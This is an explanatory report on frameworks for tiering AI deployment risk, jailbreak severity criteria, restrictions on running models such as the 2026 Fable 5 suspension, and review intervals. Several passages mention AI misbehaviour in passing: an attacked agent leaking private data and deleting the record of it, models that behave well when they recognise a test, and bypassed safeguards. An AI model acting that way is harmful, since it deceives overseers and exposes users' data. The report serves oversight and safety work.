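| Exposure | 1 (narrow) to 4 (broad) |
| Assurance of the controls | None, or L0 to L3 |
| State of the evidence | Current, stale or unresolved |
| Detection | Poor, moderate or good, and whether harm might begin before anyone notices the failure |

The levels of assurance distinguish having a safeguard from knowing that it works. At L0 the safeguard exists, and at L1 someone has reviewed its design. At L2 it has met a preset threshold in tests under difficult conditions. L3 requires an independent party to have verified the results, so a team cannot get beyond L2 by testing its own safeguard.

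A reviewer goes down the list of rules and stops at the first that fits. T1 is the strictest tier.

| Rule | Condition | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Class 3 or 4, with controls below L2, stale or unresolved evidence, or detection that may come too late | T1 |
| 2 | Class 4 or irreversible, with verified controls, current evidence and fast detection | T2, never looser |
| 3 | Class 3, with verified controls and current evidence | T2 |
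| 4 | Class 2 and exposure 3 or 4, with weak controls or evidence | T2 |
| 5 | Any other class 2 harm, or class 1 with broad exposure and weak controls | T3 |
| 6 | Everything else | T4 |

Because the method has no weights or total score, an outsider can see which rule decided the tier and challenge the rating behind it. The wording of the rules still needs work, because "verified" is the name of level L3 but must also include L2 here. Otherwise, a reversible class 3 harm whose controls had reached L2 would match none of the first five rules and be placed on T4, the loosest tier.

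### Why a safeguard does not lower the consequence class

The consequence class describes what would happen without a given safeguard, so a company gets no credit there for how good that safeguard is. Srivastava gives that credit in the rating of the controls and in the estimate of the risk that remains.

An invented comparison in R-BED shows why this matters. An agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of the failures cause harm, and the average harm costs 60 units of money. The expected loss per session is

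0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92.

The company then adds a check on its server that stops nearly all failures from causing harm. Only 1% now do, with an average cost of 70 because the harms that get through are the larger ones:

0.04 × 0.01 × 70 = 0.028.

The expected loss is almost 70 times lower, but the agent fails just as often. If the check stops working, the expected loss goes back to about 1.92. A company that had moved the agent to a looser tier because of the check would be testing the check less often, so it might not notice for some time that the check had stopped working.

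Adding another safeguard may help less than it appears to. Suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%. If the failures are independent, both fail 2% of the time. If they have the same cause, such as a shared password or supplier, both could fail up to 10% of the time, in which case the second safeguard would add nothing. Srivastava allows a company to assume that failures are independent only if it has evidence.

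### The refund agent before and after verification

Srivastava's fictional refund agent shows how verifying a safeguard can change the tier. R-BED does not assign the agent a tier, but describes it in enough detail to apply the rules. One danger is that the agent pays a refund above its limit. Srivastava calls this harm moderate and partly reversible, which presumably means class 2. If the agent handles most of the company's customer requests, exposure is 3.

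At first, testers force 25 attempts at an oversized refund, and none goes through. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the 10% limit the company set beforehand. Nobody has tested how quickly staff would notice a failure. The controls are therefore below L2 and the evidence is unresolved. Rules 1 to 3 do not apply to a reversible class 2 harm, but rule 4 does, so the pathway goes on T2.

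The company then adds a server-side check that the model cannot override. Reviewers from outside the development team force 60 attempts at an oversized refund and none succeeds, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to 6.0%. Staff also intervene in time in all ten drills. The control has now reached L3. Planted instructions can still lead the model to request an oversized refund, but the server blocks it.

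Even so, the pathway may have to stay on T2. The company still has no evidence from realistic use that the agent never completes an unauthorized refund, so a reviewer could fairly call the evidence unresolved. Srivastava therefore permits only a pilot on 5% of requests for 30 days. Once the company has that evidence, rule 5 applies and the pathway steps down to T3. It can never reach T4, because every class 2 harm fits rule 5 or an earlier rule. A class 3 harm would have started on T1 and could have stepped down only to T2.

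The agent could also show one customer's data to another. Srivastava rates this harm as moderate but irreversible, because nobody can take back a disclosure. With verified controls, this pathway goes on T2 under rule 2. With unverified controls and narrow exposure, rule 2 does not apply, and rule 5 puts the pathway on T3. If the rules are read literally, a company would therefore benefit from not verifying its safeguard. This looks like an oversight, and adding irreversible harms to rule 1 would fix it.

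### Anthropic's criteria for jailbreaks

The AI developer Anthropic approaches severity differently. In June 2026, a report that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 led to the model's temporary suspension. When the suspension ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed four criteria for rating a jailbreak:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
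- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

In a follow-up draft in July, Anthropic turned these into a scale from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Otherwise, assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it.

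Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone knew of the flaw, but today it would be level 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw. In R-BED, by contrast, the consequence class depends on the harm itself, whether or not an attacker could cause it by other means.

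Anthropic's approach makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is less useful for judging how much harm a system does. A jailbreak scores low if attackers can get the same help from a poorly protected competitor, even though the victims of an attack are no safer. The criteria also leave out accidents, such as refunds that an agent pays by mistake.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. By Anthropic's own criteria, this made the jailbreak behind the suspension minor. That may be correct, but a company should not be the only judge of whether its own model adds to what attackers can do.

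The Frontier Model Forum has since published a similar framework with four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then. A jailbreak that scores 0 may still be harmful, but companies should deal with it through their ordinary security and usage policies.

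### Oversight matrices, deployment scores and action logs

Other proposals start from the purpose of a system. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, rate how much an AI system influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, then use the two ratings together to determine the form of human oversight. For a high-risk use, such as deciding on bank loans, a person keeps authority over every decision. For a medium-high-risk use, such as predicting which students will struggle, a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. For a low-medium-risk use, such as scheduling patients' appointments, the system acts alone and people step in when something looks wrong.

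This scheme is easy to understand, but medium risk falls in the ranges for both checking beforehand and stepping in afterward. The scheme also takes little account of how quickly people would have to act. Kandikatla and Radeljić want a person to confirm or control collision avoidance in self-driving cars, where a human decision would often come too late. Patriot crews had the same problem with ballistic missiles. Neither rating depends on how well the system's safeguards have performed, so a fault found after launch might not change the level of oversight.

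*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that a system would need before operating in a particular country and field. Assessors would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Every score must reach a threshold, so a high score for auditability cannot make up for a low one for human control. The result is approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Regulators could revoke the certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved inaccurate, or the system changed beyond its approved scope.

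Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but the formula requires a score at or above the threshold. Taken literally, this would refuse the safest systems. A high score must therefore mean low risk, but the definition does not specify this.

The method in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) needs less judgment at the time of rating. A program reads the log of an attacked agent and grades the agent's worst action on a scale up to level 6. An agent reaches the top level if, for example, it sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of doing so. In tests, the method showed that one defense had allowed a leak even though the usual measure counted no successful attacks. AI models acting as judges mostly agreed with the program but tended to overlook chains of worsening actions. The grade can show how bad an incident was, but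 not what the agent might do next.

| Proposal | What it rates | Result | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava | One way a system could cause harm | One of four tiers | How severe the harm is and how many people it could reach |
| Anthropic | One jailbreak | Level 0 to 4 | Which other tools attackers could already use; whether to raise the level |
| Kandikatla and Radeljić | One use of AI | One of three forms of oversight | How much the system influences the decision; what to do about medium risk |
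| Saparning | A system in one country and field | Approval, conditional approval or refusal | Where to set the thresholds; how to turn evidence into scores |
| *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* | An agent's worst action | Level 0 to 6 | Which actions and data are off limits to the agent |

R-BED fits best for supervising a system after launch, because its ratings change with new evidence about the safeguards. But two reviewers may well disagree on whether a privacy breach is class 2 or class 3, and that can decide whether a system goes on T3 or T1. Srivastava hypothesizes that trained reviewers will agree more often than chance when they classify serious consequences. The hypothesis is untested, and agreement above chance would be a low standard for a rating with such large effects.

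### How many flagged systems would be dangerous?

As with NEWS2 alerts for sepsis, even an accurate test will mostly flag safe systems if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 deployed systems are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It would flag 90 dangerous systems and 495 safe ones, so about 15% of the flagged systems would be dangerous.

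Engineers could improve this by reducing the rate of false alarms, or by giving every flagged system a second, equally accurate test and keeping the flag only on those that fail both.

| | Systems flagged | Dangerous ones among them | Share that is dangerous | Dangerous ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 585 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| Test that wrongly flags only 1% | 189 | 90 | 48% | 10 |
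| Original test plus a second test | About 106 | 81 | 77% | 19 |

The second test removes most false alarms but almost doubles the number of dangerous systems missed. The calculation also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, but a model that behaved well in the first test because it recognized that it was being tested might do the same in the second.

Nobody knows what share of deployed AI systems is dangerous, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 10 of the 10,000 were dangerous, fewer than 2% of the flagged systems would be dangerous.

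### What military suicide prediction achieves

The US military has faced this problem with models that predict suicide. Belsher (2019), a psychologist at a military research center, described a systematic review of such models. In 2017, 21 of every 100,000 active-duty service members died by suicide. Among soldiers flagged by one military model, about 1 in 100 would be expected to die by suicide, nearly 50 times the average risk. The other 99 would be false alarms, and the model would miss more than half of the deaths.

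More recent models flag a larger share of people. Health.mil's *Suicide prevention initiative SAFEGUARD* reports that the quarter of soldiers with the highest predicted risk accounted for about 70% of suicide attempts in the six months after a routine health assessment, which is 2.8 times the average risk (70 / 25). The model identified far more of the soldiers who later attempted suicide than the assessment's own questions did, since soldiers who had denied having suicidal thoughts made 95% of the attempts. But an army that acted on the prediction would have to offer help to 2,500 of every 10,000 soldiers. These figures aren't directly comparable with Belsher's, because attempts are more common than deaths.

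### Can a cheap first tier make false alarms acceptable?

One reply is that false alarms do not matter much if the first tier is short and imposes little burden. Belsher's comparison with medicine partly supports this. Doctors may recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is at least 3%, although most of them would never develop it. This is reasonable because the drug is relatively safe and research shows that it reduces the risk. About 15% of the AI test's alarms would be correct, which is a much higher share.

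The costs can be put in a formula. Let *c* be the cost of the first tier for each flagged system, *L* the loss that a dangerous system would cause, and *e* the share of that loss that the first tier prevents. Supervising all 585 systems pays off if

585 × *c* < 90 × *e* × *L*, or roughly *c* < 0.15 × *e* × *L*.

If a dangerous system would cause $100,000 in losses and the first tier prevents half of that, the tier is worth using if it costs no more than about $7,700 per system. If it prevents only 5%, the limit falls to about $770. A first tier can be so light that it achieves almost nothing, like the daily text message that Spc. Valley had to send.

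Belsher doubted that any suicide prevention measure was as safe and effective as tamoxifen. The review found no rigorous research on the benefits or harms of using the models with real patients. A false flag could also damage a soldier's career, since the military can share health information with commanders. The SAFEGUARD trials, which began in January 2026, test a lighter response. One program offers soldiers at high predicted risk five online group sessions, which are described as mental toughness training to reduce the stigma of attending. If the trials show a benefit, even a model with many false alarms could be worth using.

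Anthropic's response to the Amazon report shows how a company can reduce the harm from false alarms. A new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. When it blocks a request, the user gets a weaker answer from an older model, which is usually better than no answer.

Staff time is harder to save. If each first review takes two working days, 585 reviews need 1,170 days, or about five people for a year. Hospital staff often missed the deadlines set by a warning score, and AI reviewers with too many cases would probably do the same. They might also move systems to a looser tier just to shorten the queue. Srivastava prohibits this and instead requires a list of the systems that nobody has the capacity to monitor. A low-burden first tier therefore handles false alarms well if a prompt second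 look releases most of the systems and there are enough people to do it.

### The incentive not to look

A company whose test results could put its product under restriction has a reason to test less, or to choose tests the product will pass. Saparning warns that companies often choose their own auditors and set the scope of an audit so that it will not find serious defects. The proposed remedy is to store each document with a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. This would expose a forged report but not a weak test that the company reported honestly.

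Companies also control much of the information. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still takes place inside the firms that develop the models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most AI labs exclude jailbreaks from the programs through which outsiders can report flaws. Anthropic opened an unusually transparent channel for Fable 5, but only after the suspension gave it a strong reason to. Similarly, soldiers are less likely to report suicidal thoughts when the Army may see their answers.

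R-BED partly counters this incentive by treating missing evidence like bad evidence. If a company does not test a system for a class 3 or 4 harm, the system goes on T1. But for a reversible class 2 harm with narrow exposure, the tier is T3 whether the evidence is good, bad or missing. A company that wants light supervision would therefore do better to underrate the harm than to hide a test result. Srivastava acknowledges that gaming the ratings is an unsolved problem.

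Someone other than the company should therefore set or at least check the consequence class. Srivastava also reserves part of the monitoring budget for random audits, regardless of tier. These audits would rarely find a dangerous system. In the example above, only 10 of the 9,415 systems that passed the test are dangerous, so an audit of 100 of them would find one about a tenth of the time. But dishonest ratings may be much more common, and an audit of 100 systems could well find several.

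## What can be restricted on a running AI system, and do the restrictions hold?

Putting a system on a stricter tier achieves little unless someone can enforce that tier's operating restrictions. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for companies that run advanced models on servers they control, sorts the options into five kinds: limits on users, frequency of use, capabilities or features, and purposes, plus shutdown. Events in 2026 tested several of these restrictions. In the most dramatic case, a US government order about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone.

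### Five kinds of restriction

| Restriction | How it works | Who can apply it | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|---|
| On users | Block certain accounts, or admit only those on a list | The provider; the deployer for its own staff and customers | Innocent people may lose access or have to prove who they are |
| On frequency | Cap the number of prompts, tool calls, users or connected applications | The provider or the deployer | Work slows down, and long tasks may stop halfway |
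| On capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can process at once, or stop customers from retraining it | Mostly the provider; a deployer can add its own filters | The system refuses some harmless requests |
| On purposes | Forbid certain applications, or remove the tools they need | The provider by contract; the deployer by removing tools | Some useful applications end, and customers must explain what they do |
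| Shutdown | Withdraw the model or cut power to its servers | The provider or the data center; the deployer for its own system | Everything that depends on the model stops |

Governments can order any of these restrictions, but a company with access to the system has to carry them out.

O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to combine these restrictions. In one of their scenarios, attackers use a model's agents to destabilize a small country. The provider caps prompts per hour for everyone except a preset list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the attackers and tightening its tracking.

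Restricting who can use a model doesn't change the model, so it helps only if it keeps out the people who would misuse it. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce undressed images of women and children. xAI responded by limiting Grok's image tools on the social network X to paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The separate Grok app still made pictures for anyone, and subscribers could still misuse the tools on X. Within a week, xAI also restricted a feature by stopping Grok's account on X from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

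xAI's new curbs on Grok also had gaps. When nine reporters tested the chatbot after the curbs were introduced, it still generated sexualized images of people, even when the reporters warned that the subjects did not consent, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported. Grok's public account on X no longer produced such images in the same numbers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. xAI had restricted the feature where it was most visible, but users could still reach it through the chatbot.

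Limiting how often a system can act reduces the harm it can do in a given time, whatever the cause. If the retailer allows its agent 100 refunds a day of at most $40 each, a fault can cost no more than $4,000 a day in refunds, whatever the fault rate. The cap gives little protection against a harm that takes only one action, such as sending the customer database to a stranger. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic set a similar cap, letting subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, after which they had to use credits. Anthropic did not present this as a safety measure, but a safety cap would work in the same way.

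Limits on capabilities usually rely on filters. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filter passed these questions to a less capable model, so a user who wanted help with a lab result also got a weaker answer.

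Limits on purposes are harder to enforce, because the same request can serve a good purpose or a bad one. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter might struggle to distinguish those scientists' questions from a poisoner's, so the provider has to know its customers or rely on a contract. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic declined Pentagon contract terms that allowed "all lawful purposes", citing autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. A deployer can enforce a limit more firmly by removing the tool that a purpose requires. An agent without access to the payment system cannot issue a refund, even if a customer persuades it to try.

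Shutdown is the simplest restriction to enforce and usually the most disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues mention two early examples, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was withdrawn after 16 hours, and Meta's Galactica, which was withdrawn after three days. Few other products depended on those models yet. Anthropic also withdrew Fable 5 after three days, but hospitals and companies were already using it.

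### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was offered only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

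On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had bypassed some of those safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

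At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered noncitizens living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m., it had cut off all users' access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

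Lutnick's letter cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Officials gave their reasons elsewhere. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department under secretary, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that other departments had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026).

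Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. By its account, the government had evidence only of a narrow bypass that turned up minor, already known software flaws. The company argued that withdrawing every model with this kind of fault would essentially stop releases of advanced models. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. A spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused a fix, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

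The accounts of the calls conflict, and each side had a reason to blame the other. Anthropic had some outside support on the severity of the bypass. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with Amazon's report, though Anthropic had shown her the report. But officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded to the warning, which is a separate issue from how severe the bypass was.

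Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable 5 remained off until the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. It returned worldwide on July 1 with a stricter filter. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

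### An order without a review date

Lutnick imposed the license requirement "until further notice". Anthropic could apply for a license, but the order set no deadline for officials to reconsider the requirement and no expiry date.

It was also unclear what would end the suspension. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Sacks said he hoped Fable 5 could return as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic could work on a fix but had little control over when the government would secure its own systems. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged the department to explain publicly what the threat was and what steps would resolve it.

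Officials reconsidered quickly, relaxing the order after 14 days and withdrawing it after 18. But Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars and held daily talks with the government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A small provider might wait much longer under the same terms because the restrictions, like those of a unit watch, stay in force until someone ends them.

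The return had no review date either. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. These triggers do not require anyone to check Anthropic's compliance on a set date.

### How a limit on foreign users became a shutdown

The order was written as a limit on users. Anthropic could not enforce it by checking users' locations, because it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The company asked some users for identity documents, but only for a few uses, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*.

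Even an accurate nationality check would have let many foreign nationals through. If 100 million people use a model and half of them are foreign nationals, a check that is right 99% of the time would still admit 500,000 foreign nationals, and each admission could be a violation.

Many people also use a model through another company's product. If the retailer's refund agent ran on Fable 5, Anthropic would know the retailer but not the shoppers who chat with it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might have to control this indirect access too, including access through internal tools and autonomous agents.

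Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was restored five days before Fable 5, probably because officials could list the organizations that would use it. They also exempted those organizations' foreign employees, which removed the nationality test that had caused the shutdown. OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

If a restriction depends on distinctions the operator cannot make, the operator will either let some prohibited activity through or shut the system down. When letting it through carries heavy penalties, a company will choose the shutdown. Restrictions are safer when they are based on something the operator can measure, as the Osprey's distance limit was. For example, a payment server can check the amount of a refund but not whether the customer is honest. Whoever writes the restrictions for a tier should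 first find out whether the operator has the information to apply them.

### What the stricter filter cost

The extra false alarms from Fable 5's new filter reflect a common tradeoff. A filter must separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, and its designers decide how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless and calls this a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

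Suppose hypothetically that 100 of every million requests are harmful. One filter blocks 90 of these and 1% of the harmless requests, while a stricter one blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. The stricter filter therefore blocks nine more harmful requests and about 20,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,200 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That may be worthwhile if answering a single harmful request could help someone attack a power grid, but not if the attacker could find the same answer with a search engine.

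At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The rate varied widely between users, and a biologist would have triggered the safeguards constantly. A single intervention can also ruin a long task. In a test of business workflows reported in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

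Better filters can interrupt fewer legitimate requests without letting more attacks through. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter, retrained it, and reported in August that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. The filter still caught questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design at that point, so professional biologists had to wait longer for relief. Version 5.1, released on September 1, cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The percentages measure how often the filters intervene, not how many harmful requests get through, although Anthropic says it verified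 that the new biology filter still generally catches harmful requests.

Anthropic also tried safeguards that users could not see. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them. Hidden ones, it said, can be narrower and so block fewer harmless requests. The company then called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologized and made the safeguards visible. Hidden restrictions are a particular problem for deployers, because staff may spend days looking for a fault in their own system when an agent's work gets worse for no apparent reason.

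### Grok's conditional return in Indonesia

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, because of the sexualized images, and allowed it back about three weeks later, according to Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk’s Grok under ‘conditional’ approval*. X Corp, which runs X, had sent the minister a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal enforcement and incident-response procedures, as Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reported. Alexander Sabar, the official who supervises digital services, said his office would keep checking whether the measures worked and could block Grok again if it found violations.

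The block had been weak. People could get around it with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another network, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*. A government that blocks a foreign service also can't change how the model behaves. The conditional return was potentially more useful than the block because X Corp promised to change the product itself.

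The arrangement resembles a step down to a looser tier, with continuing restrictions and a named official responsible for checking them, but it had no announced review date. According to Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment*, the ministry said only that it could evaluate the arrangement at any time, which does not oblige it to do so by a set date.

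Reuters published the results of its reporters' tests on February 3, three days after Sabar announced Grok's return. The tests are a good reason not to treat a company's written plan as evidence that a safeguard works, though they do not prove that X Corp broke its promises in Indonesia. Malaysia had also blocked Grok and then restored it, and its regulators said they would keep monitoring the service, according to The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision*.

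### Models that anyone can download

A provider cannot restrict a model in these ways after publishing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

Every request to a hosted model passes through servers that the provider or its partners control, so the provider can check the account, count the requests, filter the answer or refuse service. Someone who runs a downloaded copy needs no account and has no request limit. They can leave out any separate filter and retrain the model to weaken its built-in refusals. A license may forbid certain uses, but the developer has no logs to check for violations. Existing copies continue to work even if the developer deletes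 the original files.

Published weights can also make hosted models harder to protect. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to find ways around the filters on a more capable hosted model. The hosted model's provider considers keeping it available to approved customers, but shuts it down completely because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

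Deployers can still restrict their own copies of a downloaded model. If the retailer ran its refund agent on one, it could cap refunds, remove tools and have clerks check payments, and a regulator could order it to do so. Such orders would work on companies the regulator can find, but not on a criminal with a copy. If a model would be dangerous in anyone's hands, the developer has to decide on restrictions before publishing the weights. But ordinary deployers benefit from using a downloaded model because its provider cannot suddenly switch it off.

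### When a customer's model disappears

Fable 5's customers had almost no warning. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. Some companies may not have known they depended on it, because their software automatically adopted the latest version. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to search for direct and indirect connections to the suspended models, and to keep records of when access stopped and what they used instead.

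The obvious substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that remained available, but changing the model is itself an event trigger. If Fable 5 becomes unavailable on a Friday night, the retailer must either run its refund agent on Opus 4.8 without testing it or stop the agent. Even when Fable 5 is available, a filter may pass some requests to another model, so deployers should test their agents with both models.

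Human staff can take over only part of the work. If the agent handles 5,000 requests a day and a clerk needs five minutes for each, the retailer would need about 417 hours of labor a day, or about 52 clerks on eight-hour shifts. It might have to let clerks handle urgent refunds and ask other customers to wait.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers define fallbacks for customers in advance and write possible restrictions into customer contracts. They also suggest keeping a list of safety-critical customers who retain access when others lose it. This list would not have helped British hospitals in June, because the order covered foreign users everywhere. The hospitals would have needed a second model they had already tested. Paying to keep one ready may make sense for a hospital, but a small shop may reasonably prefer to close its chat window for a few days.

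Fallbacks also affect whether providers are willing to impose restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues expect restrictions to become harder to impose as more customers build on a model, because a cautious provider could lose those customers to a less cautious competitor. If customers can switch to a tested fallback, the provider has less reason to delay a restriction it believes is necessary.

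## How often should the status be reviewed, and what should a review demand?

Regular reviews should catch restrictions that are no longer needed, as well as new faults in lightly supervised systems that would otherwise go unnoticed. How far apart the reviews can be depends mainly on how much harm a fault could do before the next one.

### How much harm an interval allows

Suppose that a fault harms 10 people a day, starts at a random moment and goes unnoticed until the next review. On average it starts halfway between two reviews. With *h* harms a day and *T* days between reviews, the expected harm is therefore

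*h* × *T* / 2.

| Time between reviews | Average harms before the review | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 450 | 900 |
| 7 days | 35 | 70 |
| 1 day | 5 | 10 |

A deployer can also use this calculation to set the time between reviews. If it would accept an average of 100 harms from such a fault, the reviews can be at most 2 × 100 / 10 = 20 days apart.

The table assumes that the harm continues at a steady rate, that every review finds the fault and that someone stops the harm the same day. If each review has only a 50% chance of finding the fault, the fault goes undetected for one extra interval on average. Expected harm then triples, to 1,350 for the 90-day interval and 105 for the weekly one. If every review finds the fault but the repair takes ten days and the system keeps running unrestricted, every row gains 100 harms. Switching from weekly to daily reviews then reduces the total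 only from 135 to 105. The deployer would reduce harm more by restricting the system as soon as a review finds the fault.

Reviews also cost staff time, so the shortest interval is not always the best. Let *R* be the cost of a review, *k* the daily cost of an undetected fault and *f* the average number of new faults per day. If faults are rare, the combined daily cost of reviews and faults is about *R* / *T* + *f* × *k* × *T* / 2, which is lowest when

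*T* = √(2*R* / (*f* × *k*)).

If a review costs $2,000 and the retailer's agent develops one fault a year that causes ten wrong $40 refunds a day, the best interval is about 60 days. If the fault cost $40,000 a day instead of $400, the best interval would be six days, so a fault that does 100 times the damage justifies reviews ten times as often. The deployer of a new agent doesn't know how often faults will appear, which is a good reason to start with a short interval and lengthen it as records accumulate.

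### What continuous monitoring changes

Automated monitoring shortens the wait for faults that it can detect. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of faults after an average of one day, and the rest go unnoticed until a 90-day review. The average harm per fault falls from 450 to

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 450 = 98.

More than 90% of the remaining harm comes from faults the monitor misses, so a reviewer who only rereads the monitor's dashboard will not find what causes most of it.

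Detecting a failure also prevents no harm unless someone acts on it. Srivastava multiplies three probabilities: that the monitoring detects a failure, that someone intervenes in time, and that the intervention contains the failure. In an invented example, these are 70–90%, 60–80% and 60–80%, so the monitoring prevents between 25% and 58% of the harm, even though it detects at least 70% of the failures. The calculation assumes that the monitoring is equally good at catching harmful and harmless failures. If it mostly catches harmless ones, it prevents less harm.

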